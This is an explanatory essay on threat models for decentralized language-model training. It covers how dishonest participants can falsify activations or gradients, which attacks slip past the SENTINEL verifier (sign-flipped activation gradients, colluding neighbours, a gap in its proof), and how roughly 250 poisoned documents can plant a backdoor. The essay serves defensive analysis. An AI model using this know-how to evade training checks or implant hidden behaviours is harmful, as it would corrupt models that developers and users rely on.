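# What defences for decentralized training leave out of their threat models

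## How decentralized training works and where a participant can interfere

Decentralized training means training one AI model on machines that belong to many independent parties, usually connected over the internet. Most large language models are instead trained in data centres, where a single company owns every processor and connects them with very fast cables. In a decentralized run, a coordinator starts the run, assigns the work and owns or publishes the finished model. The workers are the machines that each do part of the computation, and they can change during the run. If the run is permissionless, anyone with suitable hardware can join, so the coordinator has to account for participants it doesn't know.

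A language model is a stack of layers, each holding weights (also called parameters), the numbers that training adjusts. In the forward pass, text enters the first layer and the last layer produces a prediction of the next token, a word or piece of a word. A number called the loss measures how bad the prediction was. The backward pass then goes through the layers in reverse and calculates which small change to each weight would lower the loss. Together, these proposed changes are called the parameter gradient. Training adjusts the weights slightly in the proposed direction and repeats the process with new text, many thousands of times. Decentralized schemes differ in how they divide this work among machines, and that division largely determines what a dishonest participant can tamper with.

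A threat model sets out which attackers a defence has to withstand. It specifies who may attack (a lone stranger, a group, or one person behind many accounts) and what their goal is, which might be to ruin the run, plant a hidden behaviour or collect a reward without working. It also specifies their access, meaning which data, weights and messages pass through their machines, as well as what they know about the model and the defence, and what the coordinator trusts without checking. Access, knowledge and trust depend heavily on the training scheme, so it helps to follow a single training step and see what each worker receives, computes and sends.

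### Data parallelism

In data parallelism, each worker holds the whole model and receives a different share of the training text. It runs the forward and backward passes on that text and sends out a parameter gradient. Either a server or the workers themselves then average the gradients. Every worker applies the same average, so their copies of the model stay identical.

A gradient is as large as the model, so sharing one after every training step is impractical over home connections. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that training a 671-billion-parameter model this way would take about 5,000 years at an upload speed of 60 megabits per second. In practical runs, each worker takes many steps alone and then shares a compressed record of how its weights have changed. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in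 which each worker was a machine with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 processors. In each round, a worker took 30 training steps on its assigned text over 20 minutes, then calculated the difference between its new weights and its starting ones. It uploaded 64 of every 4,096 entries of that difference, rounded to two bits each, and carried the remainder over to later rounds. A verifier, a machine that checks what workers send and can exclude them, scored the uploads and selected at most 20. All workers downloaded the selected uploads, averaged them and updated their copies of the model. The exchange took about 70 seconds.

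A participant in such a run can interfere at nearly every point. They can replace the assigned text or add their own examples to it. They can start from altered weights, or skip the computation and upload any numbers they like. They can register more than once. They can also copy another worker's upload, since everyone in the run can see the storage locations. To catch copying, the verifier gives a worker a negative score if their upload improves the model more on random text than on their assigned text. Every worker holds all the weights in every round, so an attacker knows about as much about the model as the coordinator does.

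### Byzantine workers and robust aggregation

Researchers call a worker Byzantine if it may send anything, whether through malice or fault. The classic defence is robust aggregation, which combines the gradients in a way that limits the effect of a minority of bad ones.

Suppose the model had a single weight, and five workers sent the gradients 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and −50. The mean is −9.16, so one worker has reversed the direction of the update and made it about nine times too large. The median, the middle value in order of size, is 1.0, close to the honest workers' mean of 1.05. Whatever number the fifth worker sends, the median stays between 1.0 and 1.1. But attackers who control three of the five workers can put the median wherever they want. That is why these methods assume an honest majority, meaning that fewer than half of the workers are malicious.

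Covenant-72B used a milder method related to the median. Lidin and colleagues rescaled each upload relative to the median size of all uploads before averaging them. In the example, this would shrink the −50 to about −1.1 and bring the mean to between 0.6 and 0.7, which is too small but has the right sign.

All of this rests on a fact about gradients. Honest workers hold the same weights and draw their text from the same pool, so their gradients are noisy estimates of one quantity. An outlier is therefore suspicious, and the middle value is a usable answer. (Real gradients have billions of entries and scatter much more than the four honest numbers above, which leaves an attacker some room to hide.)

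### Pipeline parallelism

Data parallelism requires every worker to have room for the whole model. Pipeline parallelism removes that requirement by giving each worker one stage, a group of consecutive layers. The workers pass intermediate results between stages.

*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind from Pluralis, which trained a model split into seven stages. In one step, a trainer, a light machine that holds no weights, picks a piece of text and sends it to a worker holding the first stage. That worker runs the text through its layers and returns the output, called an activation. The trainer forwards the activation to a worker holding the second stage, and so on until a worker at the seventh stage computes the loss. The trainer then goes through the stages in reverse, sending each worker its earlier input and an activation gradient, the error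 signal from the following stage. The worker repeats its forward computation, computes and keeps the parameter gradient for its own layers, and returns an activation gradient for the stage before.

Several workers, called replicas, hold the same stage and process different text. When the replicas of a stage have together processed 2,048 samples, each updates its weights from its own accumulated gradients. Every 20 steps, the replicas average a small fraction of their weights to keep the copies from diverging.

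A worker in the middle of the pipeline has much narrower access than a worker in data parallelism. It holds one stage, never sees the text, and cannot choose the data. The people who run the trainers can choose the data, and a worker at the first stage can read it. The owner of a middle worker can falsify the activation going forward, the activation gradient going back, and the weights that go into the average. A less obvious opening exists in Agora, where each worker publishes how many samples it has processed and the averaging gives more weight to replicas that have processed more. If nobody checks the count, a worker can inflate it to gain more influence over the average.

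A participant can also interfere through messages to the monitoring services. Each Agora worker monitors its own logs and shuts itself down when it finds a problem, such as invalid values in its gradients. This is a sensible guard against faults, but it runs on the contributor's own machine, and a malicious contributor would want to remove it. The system relies on a check of the software package at admission to prevent its removal.

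### The two combined: a grid of 128 workers

Most pipeline runs use replicas, so they combine both kinds of parallelism. For example, *SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) trained a small 16-layer model on 128 workers, with 16 stages and 8 replicas of each. These workers form a grid with 8 rows and 16 columns, where each row is a complete copy of the model with one layer per worker, and each column is eight workers holding the same layer.

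In each step, eight batches of text enter on the left, one per row. In each row, activations cross the 15 boundaries between columns, which takes 120 messages in total. Another 120 messages carry activation gradients back. The eight workers in each column then average their parameter gradients, exactly as in data parallelism, which makes 16 averages, one for each layer.

If the worker in row 3, column 5 sends a false activation, the eleven honest workers to its right compute on it. The loss at the end of the row and the error signal that travels back are then wrong, so the four workers to the left also compute wrong parameter gradients. When the columns average their gradients, row 3 contributes a wrong one to all 16 averages. If the worker had falsified only its parameter gradient, it would have corrupted one average. The source of the error is also hard to trace. Dolatabadi and colleagues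 point out that errors can grow from layer to layer and become noticeable only several stages later, where an honest worker gets the blame.

Robust aggregation within the columns can help when only row 3 is bad. It can fail when five malicious workers, four percent of the total, are each in a different row and a different column. Every column still has an honest majority, since none contains more than one malicious worker. But five of the eight rows carry spoiled signals, so five of the eight gradients in every column may be spoiled as well. How much harm this does depends on what the malicious workers send, but an honest majority of workers in each column is not enough to show that aggregation is safe.

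The rows are less fixed in a real run. Agora's trainers choose a worker for each stage at random, with faster workers more likely to be chosen, so a malicious worker's partners keep changing.

### Why the median does not work on activations

A natural extension is to apply the median to the activations themselves, taking the middle one of the eight that the workers in column 5 send.

But the eight activations come from different texts. If row 1 is processing a recipe and row 2 a piece of computer code, their activations should differ, so a large difference is no sign of cheating. The median would also be useless to the next stage, which needs the activation for its own text, not a blend of eight. *Exploring the Robustness of Decentralized Training for Large Language Models* (Lu, Dai and colleagues, 2023) points out that activations vary more with the training data than gradients do, so combining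 them by averaging cannot keep training accurate. It adds that many coordinators have the resources for only one pipeline, which leaves nothing to compare.

A defence could still use the average only to detect attackers, without replacing anything. Dolatabadi and colleagues tried this against attackers who re-sent old activations. Comparing each worker with the average of its column at the same step caught every attacker, but only 23 percent of the workers it flagged were malicious, which is not much different from flagging everyone. The model finished with a loss of 6.2, against 3.8 for a run without attackers. A baseline built up over many earlier steps did far better, and their defence, SENTINEL, is based on this approach.

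The direct alternative is to give two workers the same stage and the same text, so that their outputs can be compared. Lu and colleagues proposed redundant computation of this sort. The obvious objection is that full duplication uses half of the computing power for checking.

### Shared reinforcement learning

Some runs avoid exchanging gradients with strangers. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems, an automatic checker scores the attempts, and training makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. Producing the attempts takes a lot of computing and is easy to distribute to outside participants.

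*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company Prime Intellect used decentralized training on an existing 32-billion-parameter model. A worker downloads the current weights, generates answers to mathematics and programming problems, and submits the text. Verifiers check the submission. Trusted machines then compute the parameter gradients and send out new weights through trusted relay servers.

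The worker knows the entire model but can influence it only through the text it submits. The worker's owner can edit that text, generate it with a smaller model, pick easy problems, or cut answers short to save work. Each of the last three has its own countermeasure. To detect a substituted model, the verifier recomputes a fingerprint that the worker must submit of the model's internal state during writing. A formula assigns the problems so that the owner can't pick easy ones, and an answer must end at a point where the model was reasonably likely to stop. Scores seem less well protected, because the workers themselves run the tests on generated programs. The check that Jaghouar and colleagues describe for reported rewards is whether they fall within set bounds, so a false score inside those bounds would pass.

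### Runs that have taken place

All three arrangements have had outside participants. *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, by Snewin, describes the software behind Node0, Agora's predecessor. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* lists the company's runs with their dates.

| Run | Date | Arrangement | Parameters | Participants | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-2 | May 2025 | Shared reinforcement learning | 32 billion | More than 800 machines | Epoch AI |
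| Node0-7.5B | September 2025 | Pipeline with replicas | 7.5 billion | Over 1,700 consumer GPUs | Snewin |
| Covenant-72B | Published March 2026 | Data parallelism | 72 billion | At least 70 in all, about 17 per round | Lidin and colleagues |
| Pluralis-8B | May 2026 | Pipeline with replicas | 8.6 billion | 330 contributed machines | Avraham and colleagues |

At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralized pretraining runs had used about a thousandth of the computing power used to train the leading models, though the gap was closing. *ImportAI 449* (2026) described Covenant-72B as a model that would have pleased people in 2023 or 2024.

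They are still large enough to attract attackers. Cruz reports in *Orion-100B* that Macrocosmos opened a 15-billion-parameter pipeline run to all comers in June 2025, and that it collapsed almost at once from overload and adversarial attacks. He does not say what the attackers did. The company's later 100-billion-parameter run used 48 GPUs, in 16 stages with three replicas each, and left participation by untrusted machines for a later phase. The cost of hardware also affects who can attack. Cruz says a machine fit for Covenant-72B rents for around $50 an hour, while a single GPU of the kind in his own run costs about $1.25.

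Even the open runs leave much under the coordinator's control. In Pluralis-8B, only the company's own machines combined the replicas' weights, and its services admitted new workers and stored the checkpoints they started from. Avraham and colleagues say that the run was not decentralized in this respect. The trusted part can also change between runs. Pluralis-13B, in September 2026, tested direct routing between workers in place of centralized trainers. A trainer that sees every activation is a convenient place for a verifier, but a defence that relies on this must put its verifier elsewhere once workers pass activations directly to each other.

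## Listing what a defence assumes, with SENTINEL as the example

A paper on a defence rarely lists everything the defence assumes in one place. Some assumptions are in the formal threat model, and the rest are in footnotes, experimental settings and the conditions of a theorem. A reader can find them by following the defence step by step and asking what must be true of the participants for each step to work. SENTINEL, which Pluralis published in March 2026, is a good example because Dolatabadi and colleagues state most of their assumptions openly, though in half a dozen places. They designed it to need less computation than an older defence, which checks each worker by repeating its computation.

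### Doing the work twice

Lu, Dai and colleagues first proposed their redundant computation scheme in 2023 and set it out in *Position* (2024). It is designed for a single pipeline without replicas. Each worker holds its own layers and a copy of the previous worker's layers. If workers A, B and C are consecutive, B sends C its output, as usual, and also the input it received from A. C runs that input through its copy of B's layers and raises an alert if the result differs from B's output.

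B could get around this by inventing an input, computing on it correctly and sending C both the input and the output. So A also sends its output directly to C, which checks it against the input B reported. The backward pass works the same way in the other direction.

Lu and colleagues give this scheme a detection rate of 100 percent, which they regard as logically proven and did not measure separately. The logic holds for the attacker they consider, who controls one worker at a time, but two neighbouring workers acting together can defeat the check. If B and C collude, B can send a false output and C can compute correctly on it without reporting it. The next worker, D, then checks C's computation and finds no error.

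An alert also doesn't identify which worker is dishonest. When C raises one, B may have cheated, A may have sent different values to B and C, or C may be lying. Lu and colleagues therefore route all messages through a central server that attackers cannot compromise. This rules out A, and the pipeline skips both B and C for that step. They also assume that the first and last workers are honest, since these hold the training text and the correct answers.

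An exact comparison of outputs works only if two honest machines get the same answer. In the 2023 version of the work, Lu and colleagues turned off dropout, which disables random parts of the network during training, so that the copies would match. Different processors can also round numbers differently. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* addresses this rounding problem for a related scheme, in which an auditor repeats the training and uses a binary search to find the step where the results diverge.

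Lu and colleagues tested their scheme by fine-tuning existing models on six machines. In one test, an attacker reversed the sign of the activations passing through a stage of a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 model. The model's perplexity, a measure derived from the loss for which lower is better, rose from 35.3 to 185.1. With the defence it was 19.1, lower than in the run without an attack. They suspect that skipping layers had reduced overfitting. If so, the unattacked run was a poor baseline for judging how much the defence harms model quality.

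The extra computation that duplication requires is easier to estimate. Dolatabadi and colleagues compared duplication with SENTINEL on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. They report that duplication catches every attacker at 6,483 tokens per second, while SENTINEL caught 87.2 percent of them at 12,966. The second speed is exactly twice the first, and they introduce the comparison with the word "conceptually", so they probably calculated the figures for duplication rather than measured them. They also describe a simpler scheme than the one Lu and colleagues proposed, in which half of the workers repeat what the other half do. With only two answers, a mismatch shows that someone is wrong but not who. Still, a factor of two is a fair estimate, since both versions perform every computation twice.

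### How SENTINEL decides whom to exclude

SENTINEL checks whether a signal resembles what workers at that stage usually send. It never works out the correct signal, which would take much more computation.

A verifier sits between each pair of consecutive stages and sees every activation and activation gradient that crosses. During a warm-up, 1,000 of the 5,000 steps in the main tests, only honest workers take part. The verifier uses this time to build a baseline for the activations of each stage and another for the activation gradients. A baseline is a running average. After each step, the verifier updates the one for activations as follows:

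new baseline = 0.9 × old baseline + 0.1 × average of this step's activations

Each step's influence halves about every seven steps, so the baseline follows the model as it changes but smooths out differences between batches of text. For activation gradients, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and the influence halves about every three steps. After the warm-up, the verifier leaves suspicious signals out of the average.

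The verifier then measures how far each new signal is from the baseline in four ways. The mean absolute difference is the average gap between corresponding entries. The normalized Euclidean distance compares entries after rescaling both lists of numbers to the same mean and spread, so it reflects differences in pattern but not in size. The sign flip ratio is the share of entries whose sign differs from the baseline's. The sliced Wasserstein distance projects the numbers onto random directions and compares how they are distributed along each.

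A small example shows why one measure is not enough. Suppose the baseline is (2, −1, 1, −2). One attacker flips every sign and sends (−2, 1, −1, 2), and another triples every value and sends (6, −3, 3, −6). The mean absolute difference from the baseline is 3 in both cases. The sign flip ratio is 100 percent for the first attacker and zero for the second. The normalized distance also misses the second attacker, because tripling leaves the pattern unchanged. A signal counts as suspicious if any of the four measures is out of range.

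To set the range, the verifier keeps the distances it accepted over the last 100 steps and finds their quartiles. Suppose the middle value is 1.0 and the middle half of the distances lies between 0.9 and 1.1, a spread of 0.2. With a multiplier of 1.5, the verifier accepts distances within 0.3 of the middle value, from 0.7 to 1.3, so a distance that is too small also raises an alarm. The verifier keeps adjusting the multiplier so that only a chosen share of past distances falls outside the range. In the main tests, this share was one in 10,000 for activations. Eight workers produce only about 800 distances in 100 steps, so the range has to be wide enough to cover nearly all of them.

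The verifier excludes a worker for a single suspicious signal only if the signal is extreme, at 100 times the threshold. Otherwise it adds one to the worker's violation count, bans the worker when the count reaches five, and subtracts one after 100 clean steps in a row. This protects honest workers who happen to receive unusual text. If more than half of the workers at a stage look suspicious at once, the verifier treats this as a natural change in training and lets them all pass.

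The remaining steps limit how errors spread along the pipeline. When a verifier finds a suspicious activation, it passes the activation on but flags the batch, so that later verifiers leave it out of their baselines and don't blame the workers who process it. In the backward pass, the verifiers replace the gradients computed from that activation with the baseline for activation gradients before they reach the workers in that row. If the suspicious signal is itself an activation gradient, the earlier stages receive the baseline in its place. Workers see no change in the flow of messages, so an attacker doesn't learn that a verifier has flagged anything.

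A baseline is a poor substitute for a real gradient because it is unrelated to the text the row is processing. Dolatabadi and colleagues point out that the substitution does no visible harm while only a few workers receive the baseline, because the other rows still supply useful updates. The method therefore depends on most rows being clean at any one time. This differs from requiring an honest majority at each stage, as the earlier example of five attackers in five different rows shows.

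### The main tests

Most tests used a Llama 3-style model with 0.6 billion parameters on the grid described above, with 16 stages and 8 replicas. Dolatabadi and colleagues simulated the 128 workers on one to three machines with eight processors each. They trained for 5,000 steps and measured the loss on text the model had not seen.

Without a defence, the simplest attacks ruined the run. When malicious workers sent zeros as activations, the loss ended at 11.76, against 3.82 with no attackers. A model that gave the same probability to each of the roughly 128,000 tokens in Llama 3's vocabulary would have the same loss, so the attacked model predicted no better than chance. With SENTINEL, the loss was 3.81. The verifiers needed 6.5 steps on average to ban an attacker, little more than the five violations that the rule requires.

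In a harder test that mixed the attacks, three of the eight workers at each open stage were malicious, and all of them began attacking at the same time. Each used a randomly chosen method to attack either activations or activation gradients. On C4, a large collection of web text, 83.7 percent of the workers the verifiers banned were malicious (precision), and the verifiers banned 92.3 percent of the malicious workers (recall). The loss was 3.831, compared with 3.821 without attackers.

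Dolatabadi and colleagues give no head counts, but we can infer them. Their settings keep the first stage and the last two honest, which leaves 13 stages with 3 attackers each, or 39 attackers in total. A recall of 92.3 percent therefore means that SENTINEL caught 36 attackers and missed 3, and a precision of 83.7 percent means that it also banned 7 honest workers. Those 7 bans hardly affect the loss, but they would matter to a coordinator who pays contributors or needs their hardware.

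| Test | Workers | Steps | Precision | Recall | Loss with SENTINEL | Loss without attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B model, C4, mixed attacks | 128 | 5,000 | 83.7% | 92.3% | 3.831 | 3.821 |
| 0.6B model, OpenWebText, mixed attacks | 128 | 5,000 | 91.9% | 87.2% | 3.784 | 3.778 |
| 0.6B model, C4, mixed attacks, long run | 128 | 30,000 | 76.0% | 86.4% | 3.357 | 3.347 |
| 4B model, FineWeb, activation attacks | 176 | 5,000 | 94.9% | 68.6% | 3.714 | 3.668 |
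| 0.6B model, SWARM, mixed attacks | 128 | 2,500 | 100% | 66.7% | – | – |

The losses in the last two columns are close in every row that has them. In the long run, half of the workers at each open stage were malicious, but only one attacked at a time, so the attack was milder than that share suggests. A smaller 0.25-billion-parameter model did less well under the same conditions, with a final loss of 3.747 on C4, against 3.650 without attackers.

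In the run with the 4-billion-parameter model, SENTINEL missed almost a third of the attackers, and the loss was 0.046 higher than without attackers. Dolatabadi and colleagues used small batches to fit the run on the available hardware. The model saw about 490 million tokens, or one for every eight parameters. A common rule of thumb for training a model efficiently is twenty tokens per parameter. So the test shows that the method runs on a larger model, but it covers only the very beginning of training.

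The SENTINEL paper also reports a test on a 1.2-billion-parameter model with 64 workers, without much tuning. Against attackers who re-sent old activations, recall was 100 percent and precision was 37.5 percent. A verifier that banned every worker at the open stages would have scored the same, because 37.5 percent of the workers at each of those stages were malicious. The main settings had come from trial runs on each configuration. A coordinator about to start a single large run may not have the resources for trial runs, and cannot test against the attackers it will actually face.

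The most realistic test used SWARM, an existing system in which trainers send each batch to whichever worker is free, much as in Agora. Each of the 128 workers was a separate rented cloud machine, and 32 trainers also acted as verifiers. Every trainer kept its own baselines, but the trainers pooled their violation counts. Every banned worker was an attacker, but a third of the attackers escaped a ban in the mixed test, as did a quarter in a test with gradient attacks alone. The loss still kept falling in both tests, whereas the attacks disrupted training when there was no verification.

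Under free routing, but not in the fixed grid, an undetected attacker eventually works for every trainer and can distort all their baselines. The trainers may then accuse the honest workers at the attacker's stage. Dolatabadi and colleagues left this problem for later work. It may matter more in much larger runs, such as the one Snewin describes.

### The attacks that SENTINEL missed

On C4, SENTINEL detected none of the malicious workers in four attacks on activation gradients. In one attack, the workers reversed the sign of the whole gradient. In the other three, they reversed the signs of a random 1, 10 or 30 percent of its entries. The final losses were between 3.89 and 3.99, about the same as with no defence.

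Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that attacks which escape detection do little harm. They plotted more than 75 attack set-ups, and SENTINEL tended to catch the ones that raised the loss most. Their argument is well supported as a claim about keeping a training run from failing. None of the four missed attacks came close to the losses of 8 to 12 that the worst detected attacks would have caused.

But the paper in places calls the harm from the missed attacks "negligible", which understates it. The loss was 3.82 without an attack, and the missed attacks raised it by 0.07 to 0.17. When Dolatabadi and colleagues repeated two other tests with five random starting points, the standard deviation of the loss was below 0.01, so these increases are unlikely to be chance. Training the unattacked model six times as long, for 30,000 steps instead of 5,000, lowered the loss by 0.47. The worst of the four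 attacks raised it by more than a third of that amount. And since SENTINEL doesn't detect these attackers, they stay in the run to the end.

In one of these cases, where attackers reversed 1 percent of the signs on OpenWebText, SENTINEL made the loss slightly worse, at 3.990 compared with 3.957 without it. Its recall was 16.7 percent and its precision 12.1 percent. If there were 24 attackers, as the other percentages in that series suggest, SENTINEL caught four of them and banned 29 honest workers.

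All four attacks change signs and leave sizes alone, which suggests an explanation. Activation gradients depend heavily on the text, so over many texts they may average out to nearly zero. A gradient and its reversed copy would then be about equally far from the baseline. The sign flip ratio wouldn't help either, because honest gradients would also disagree with such a baseline on about half of their signs. Many activation entries, by contrast, keep the same sign from text to text, and SENTINEL caught every worker who reversed their activations. If this explanation is right, a better-tuned threshold won't solve the problem. Duplicated computation would catch a reversed gradient immediately, because it compares the signal with the correct answer for the same text.

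The tests also count only a higher average loss on ordinary text as harm. An attacker who wants the model to misbehave on one particular phrase would prefer the loss to stay normal. The tests don't cover that attacker, so a low loss after an undetected attack is no evidence that the model is free of such behaviour.

### What the theorem proves

Dolatabadi and colleagues also support their view of missed attacks with a theorem. Theorem 3.1 assumes that fewer than half of the workers at every stage are malicious, that the verifiers use a fixed threshold, and that nobody cheats when the replicas average their parameter gradients. Under these assumptions, training approaches a stationary point, where the gradient is zero and small changes to the weights no longer help. It may not reach that point exactly, but the remaining distance is proportional to the threshold.

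This guarantee is weaker than it may sound, because a stationary point need not be a good model. The formal version in Appendix E bounds the average size of the gradient, whereas the main text refers to closeness to the optimal solution. The theorem also covers a simpler training method than the one in the experiments, and it assumes a fixed threshold, which the experiments did not use.

The proof has four steps. In the first, each malicious worker alters its signal by at most some amount ε. If a fraction γ of the workers at a stage are malicious, the baseline moves by at most γε, because the honest workers dilute the change. The second step, Lemma E.2, bounds how far the alteration can move the verifier's measurement. The third bounds how far it can move the parameter gradient, and the fourth shows that training with limited gradient errors still ends near a stationary point.

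The lemma uses a constant L, which limits how quickly the measured distance can change when the signals change. Altering the signal by ε moves the distance by at most Lε. The shift in the baseline moves it by at most another Lγε. Together the attackers can move it by at most L(1 + γ)ε. If this is no more than the verifier's tolerance τ, there is no alarm. So an alteration is certain to escape detection if

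ε ≤ τ / (L(1 + γ)).

Dolatabadi and colleagues then write that a worker can remain undetected "only if" its alteration is this small. This is the converse of what the lemma proves. L limits how fast the distance can grow as the alteration grows, but the lemma doesn't show that the distance must grow at all, so it doesn't rule out a large alteration going undetected.

In a signal with a single entry and a baseline of 0, an attacker could send −1 instead of the honest value of 1. Both values are at a distance of 1 from the baseline, so the verifier measures no change, even though the alteration is 2. With L = 1, a quarter of the workers malicious and a tolerance of 0.1, the formula allows undetected alterations of at most 0.08, and this one is 25 times as large. The reversed gradients that SENTINEL failed to detect are the same kind of alteration on a larger scale, so the gap in the proof also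 matters in practice.

The limit on ε reappears in the final theorem, where it connects detection with convergence. Without the converse, the theorem covers only attackers who keep their alterations below the limit, whereas a coordinator would want it to cover every attacker who escapes detection.

A weaker version of the claim holds for the mean absolute difference. If the honest signal and the false one are both within a distance R of the baseline, they are at most 2R apart, so passing the test does limit the alteration. But R has to allow for the ordinary scatter of honest signals, so no threshold that honest workers can pass will bring the limit close to zero.

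The third step then becomes doubtful, because it assumes that alterations are small enough for later stages to respond in proportion, and an alteration may be as large as the differences between honest signals. The step also multiplies together the factors by which each later stage can enlarge an error. If ten later stages could each enlarge it by half, the product would be about 58. The theorem gives no value for this product, so its bound could be too loose to be useful.

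The claim that undetected attacks are harmless depends on SENTINEL's tests, which cover a limited set of attacks. This doesn't show that SENTINEL fails where those tests succeeded. In one further test, the attackers knew the method and imitated its baseline, and SENTINEL caught them all.

### The assumptions in one place

The table below lists the conditions SENTINEL requires. Two of them are not in the formal threat model but follow from the method or the experimental settings.

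| Assumption | Where it appears in the paper | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| The verifiers are honest and see every signal | Formal threat model | All detection, since only verifiers keep baselines and ban workers |
| Honest workers run the first and last stages | Footnote to the threat model; the experiments add the second-to-last stage | Correct training text, answers and loss |
| Fewer than half of the workers at each stage are malicious | Formal threat model | A baseline that reflects honest work |
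| Only honest workers take part in the warm-up | Description of the method, defended in a list of questions and answers | The first baselines and thresholds |
| Nobody cheats when replicas average parameter gradients | Footnote to the theorem | The weights themselves, which SENTINEL does not check |
| Attackers coordinate only to a limited extent | Footnote to the threat model and experimental settings | Most rows being clean at any one time |
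| Honest workers process similar text | Reasoning behind the method | Telling unusual text from cheating |
| The coordinator can tune the thresholds beforehand | Experimental settings | A tolerable number of false alarms |

A company that runs the project itself can afford to meet several of these assumptions. Dolatabadi and colleagues estimate that a trainer acting as verifier costs about 15 cents an hour to rent, compared with $1.21 for a worker in a 4-billion-parameter run. Trainers run by volunteers would need some form of authentication, which the paper leaves to future work.

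Keeping the outer stages honest takes more hardware. In the main tests, 3 of the 16 stages had to be honest, which was 24 of the 128 workers. In a model split into seven stages, as in Agora, the first and last alone make up two sevenths of every pipeline. A coordinator who has to supply that much of the hardware gains less from opening the run to strangers.

The honest warm-up requires the coordinator to run at least one complete pipeline alone. Dolatabadi and colleagues give the example of a 40-layer model whose training starts on 40 trusted machines, with 280 public ones added later. They consider this normal practice and argue that the trusted pipeline remains useful later, when volunteers drop out. Starting verification earlier would be risky for honest participants, because in their tests the verifiers raised many false alarms until about the thousandth step.

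SENTINEL assumes an honest majority at each stage. With eight replicas per stage, four malicious workers at one stage break this assumption, even if everyone else in the run is honest. Assigning workers to stages at random makes this less likely, and the paper includes a lemma on how much less. Even with an honest majority at each stage, false alarms rose when more than 60 percent of the attackers acted together. In most of the tests, only a fraction of the attackers started at the same time.

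SENTINEL's assumption about averaging leaves one kind of attack for another defence to handle. A worker can send normal activations and activation gradients while contributing a false parameter gradient for its own layers, which SENTINEL does not check. Dolatabadi and colleagues refer the reader to robust aggregation for this, and report that two standard methods can run alongside SENTINEL.

Their Appendix B also lists threats that the paper does not try to address:

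- Free-riding: a participant does little or no work but collects the reward or the finished model.
- Model poisoning and backdoors: a participant plants a weakness or a hidden behaviour.
- Privacy violations: a participant works out private information from the signals or gradients.
- Manipulation of reputation or credit: a participant exaggerates their contribution to earn more.

The boundary is less sharp in practice. SENTINEL would probably flag a free-rider who sends zeros or old activations to save computing, since it caught both in the tests. But the experiments don't include flooding the system with submissions or dropping essential updates, although the appendix lists both as training disruption, the threat SENTINEL is meant to stop.

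Backdoors are the most serious item on the list for anyone who relies on the outer stages being honest. Dolatabadi and colleagues justify that assumption partly by the risk that an attacker in those stages could poison the data or the labels. But an attacker can insert a backdoor without access to either end of the pipeline. Gensyn's *Backdoor in the Middle* reports an attack that did so while controlling a single stage.

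## Poisoned training data and poisoned model outputs

In data poisoning, an attacker adds harmful examples to the training text and then runs the coordinator's training software unmodified. This can plant a backdoor, an unwanted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Checks on the computation can't detect the attack because the activations and gradients are computed correctly.

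A worker's text might include a page that teaches the model to write insecure code after a certain phrase. If the worker computes the gradient for that page correctly, an auditor who repeats the calculation gets the same numbers, and a cryptographic proof that the worker followed the training program is valid. In a pipeline, a duplicate worker finds no mismatch, and a verifier like SENTINEL's sees at most one slightly odd text among thousands. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) point out in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* that such a participant can even hand over their whole dataset and prove that they computed honestly. Where there is no agreed right answer, as in content moderation, they can also insist that the data reflects their sincere opinion.

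### Who supplies the text

The options for a defence depend on where the training text comes from. In some runs the coordinator supplies it. Agora's trainers choose the text, and SENTINEL assumes that the first and last stages are honest, so attackers don't control it. In data parallelism, though, workers can ignore the text they are assigned. Covenant-72B compares how much a worker's upload helps on assigned text and on random text, which would probably catch a worker who ignored the assigned text. It would probably miss one who trained on all of the assigned text plus a few extra pages, because the upload would still help most on the assigned text.

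In other runs, the workers bring their own data. This is usual in federated learning, where each participant, such as a hospital or phone owner, trains on records that never leave their machine. The coordinator can't read these records, so it can't filter them.

Training data can be poisoned even when everyone in the run is honest, because a stranger can edit a web page that the coordinator later collects. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2023 that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 percent of the tokens in Wikipedia, which would be about 0.27 percent of Dolma, a widely used training collection. The threat is the same for a company that trains in its own data centre.

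### How many documents a backdoor needs

Researchers used to state how much data an attacker had to poison as a share of the training data. One earlier experiment let the attacker poison 0.1 percent, which in a run on 100 billion tokens would mean 100,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each. This measure made large models look safer than small ones, since they train on more text.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training data. They trained models with 0.6, 2, 7 and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text and repeated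 each combination three times, for 72 models in total. The poison taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They chose this behaviour because they could measure it without further training, by the rise in perplexity when the trigger was present.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest model had seen over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The perplexity increase passed 200 by the end of training, and Souly and colleagues count anything above 50 as a success. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them made up 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035 percent of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest. The backdoors also appeared at about the same point in each run, after the model had seen a similar number of poisoned documents.

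In a decentralized run on 100 billion tokens, 250 poisoned documents of 1,000 tokens each would make up 0.00025 percent of the training data. If 128 workers supplied equal shares, each would supply about 781 million tokens, and a single malicious worker could fit all 250 documents into 0.03 percent of its share. Spread evenly, that is one poisoned document for every 3.1 million tokens. If the worker shared an update after every million tokens, about two thirds of its updates would contain no poison, and each of the others would contain one poisoned document in a thousand. Robust aggregation is unlikely to treat any of these updates as an outlier.

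Taking the median of the workers' gradients for each weight might still weaken a backdoor by accident. When only one worker has seen a trigger phrase, the other workers' gradients for the weights connected with it should be close to zero, so the median would be too. But the median would also erase any rare fact that only one worker's text contained, which is a serious loss for a language model. Souly and colleagues used ordinary averaging, so their experiments don't show how many documents an attacker would need if the gradients were combined by median instead.

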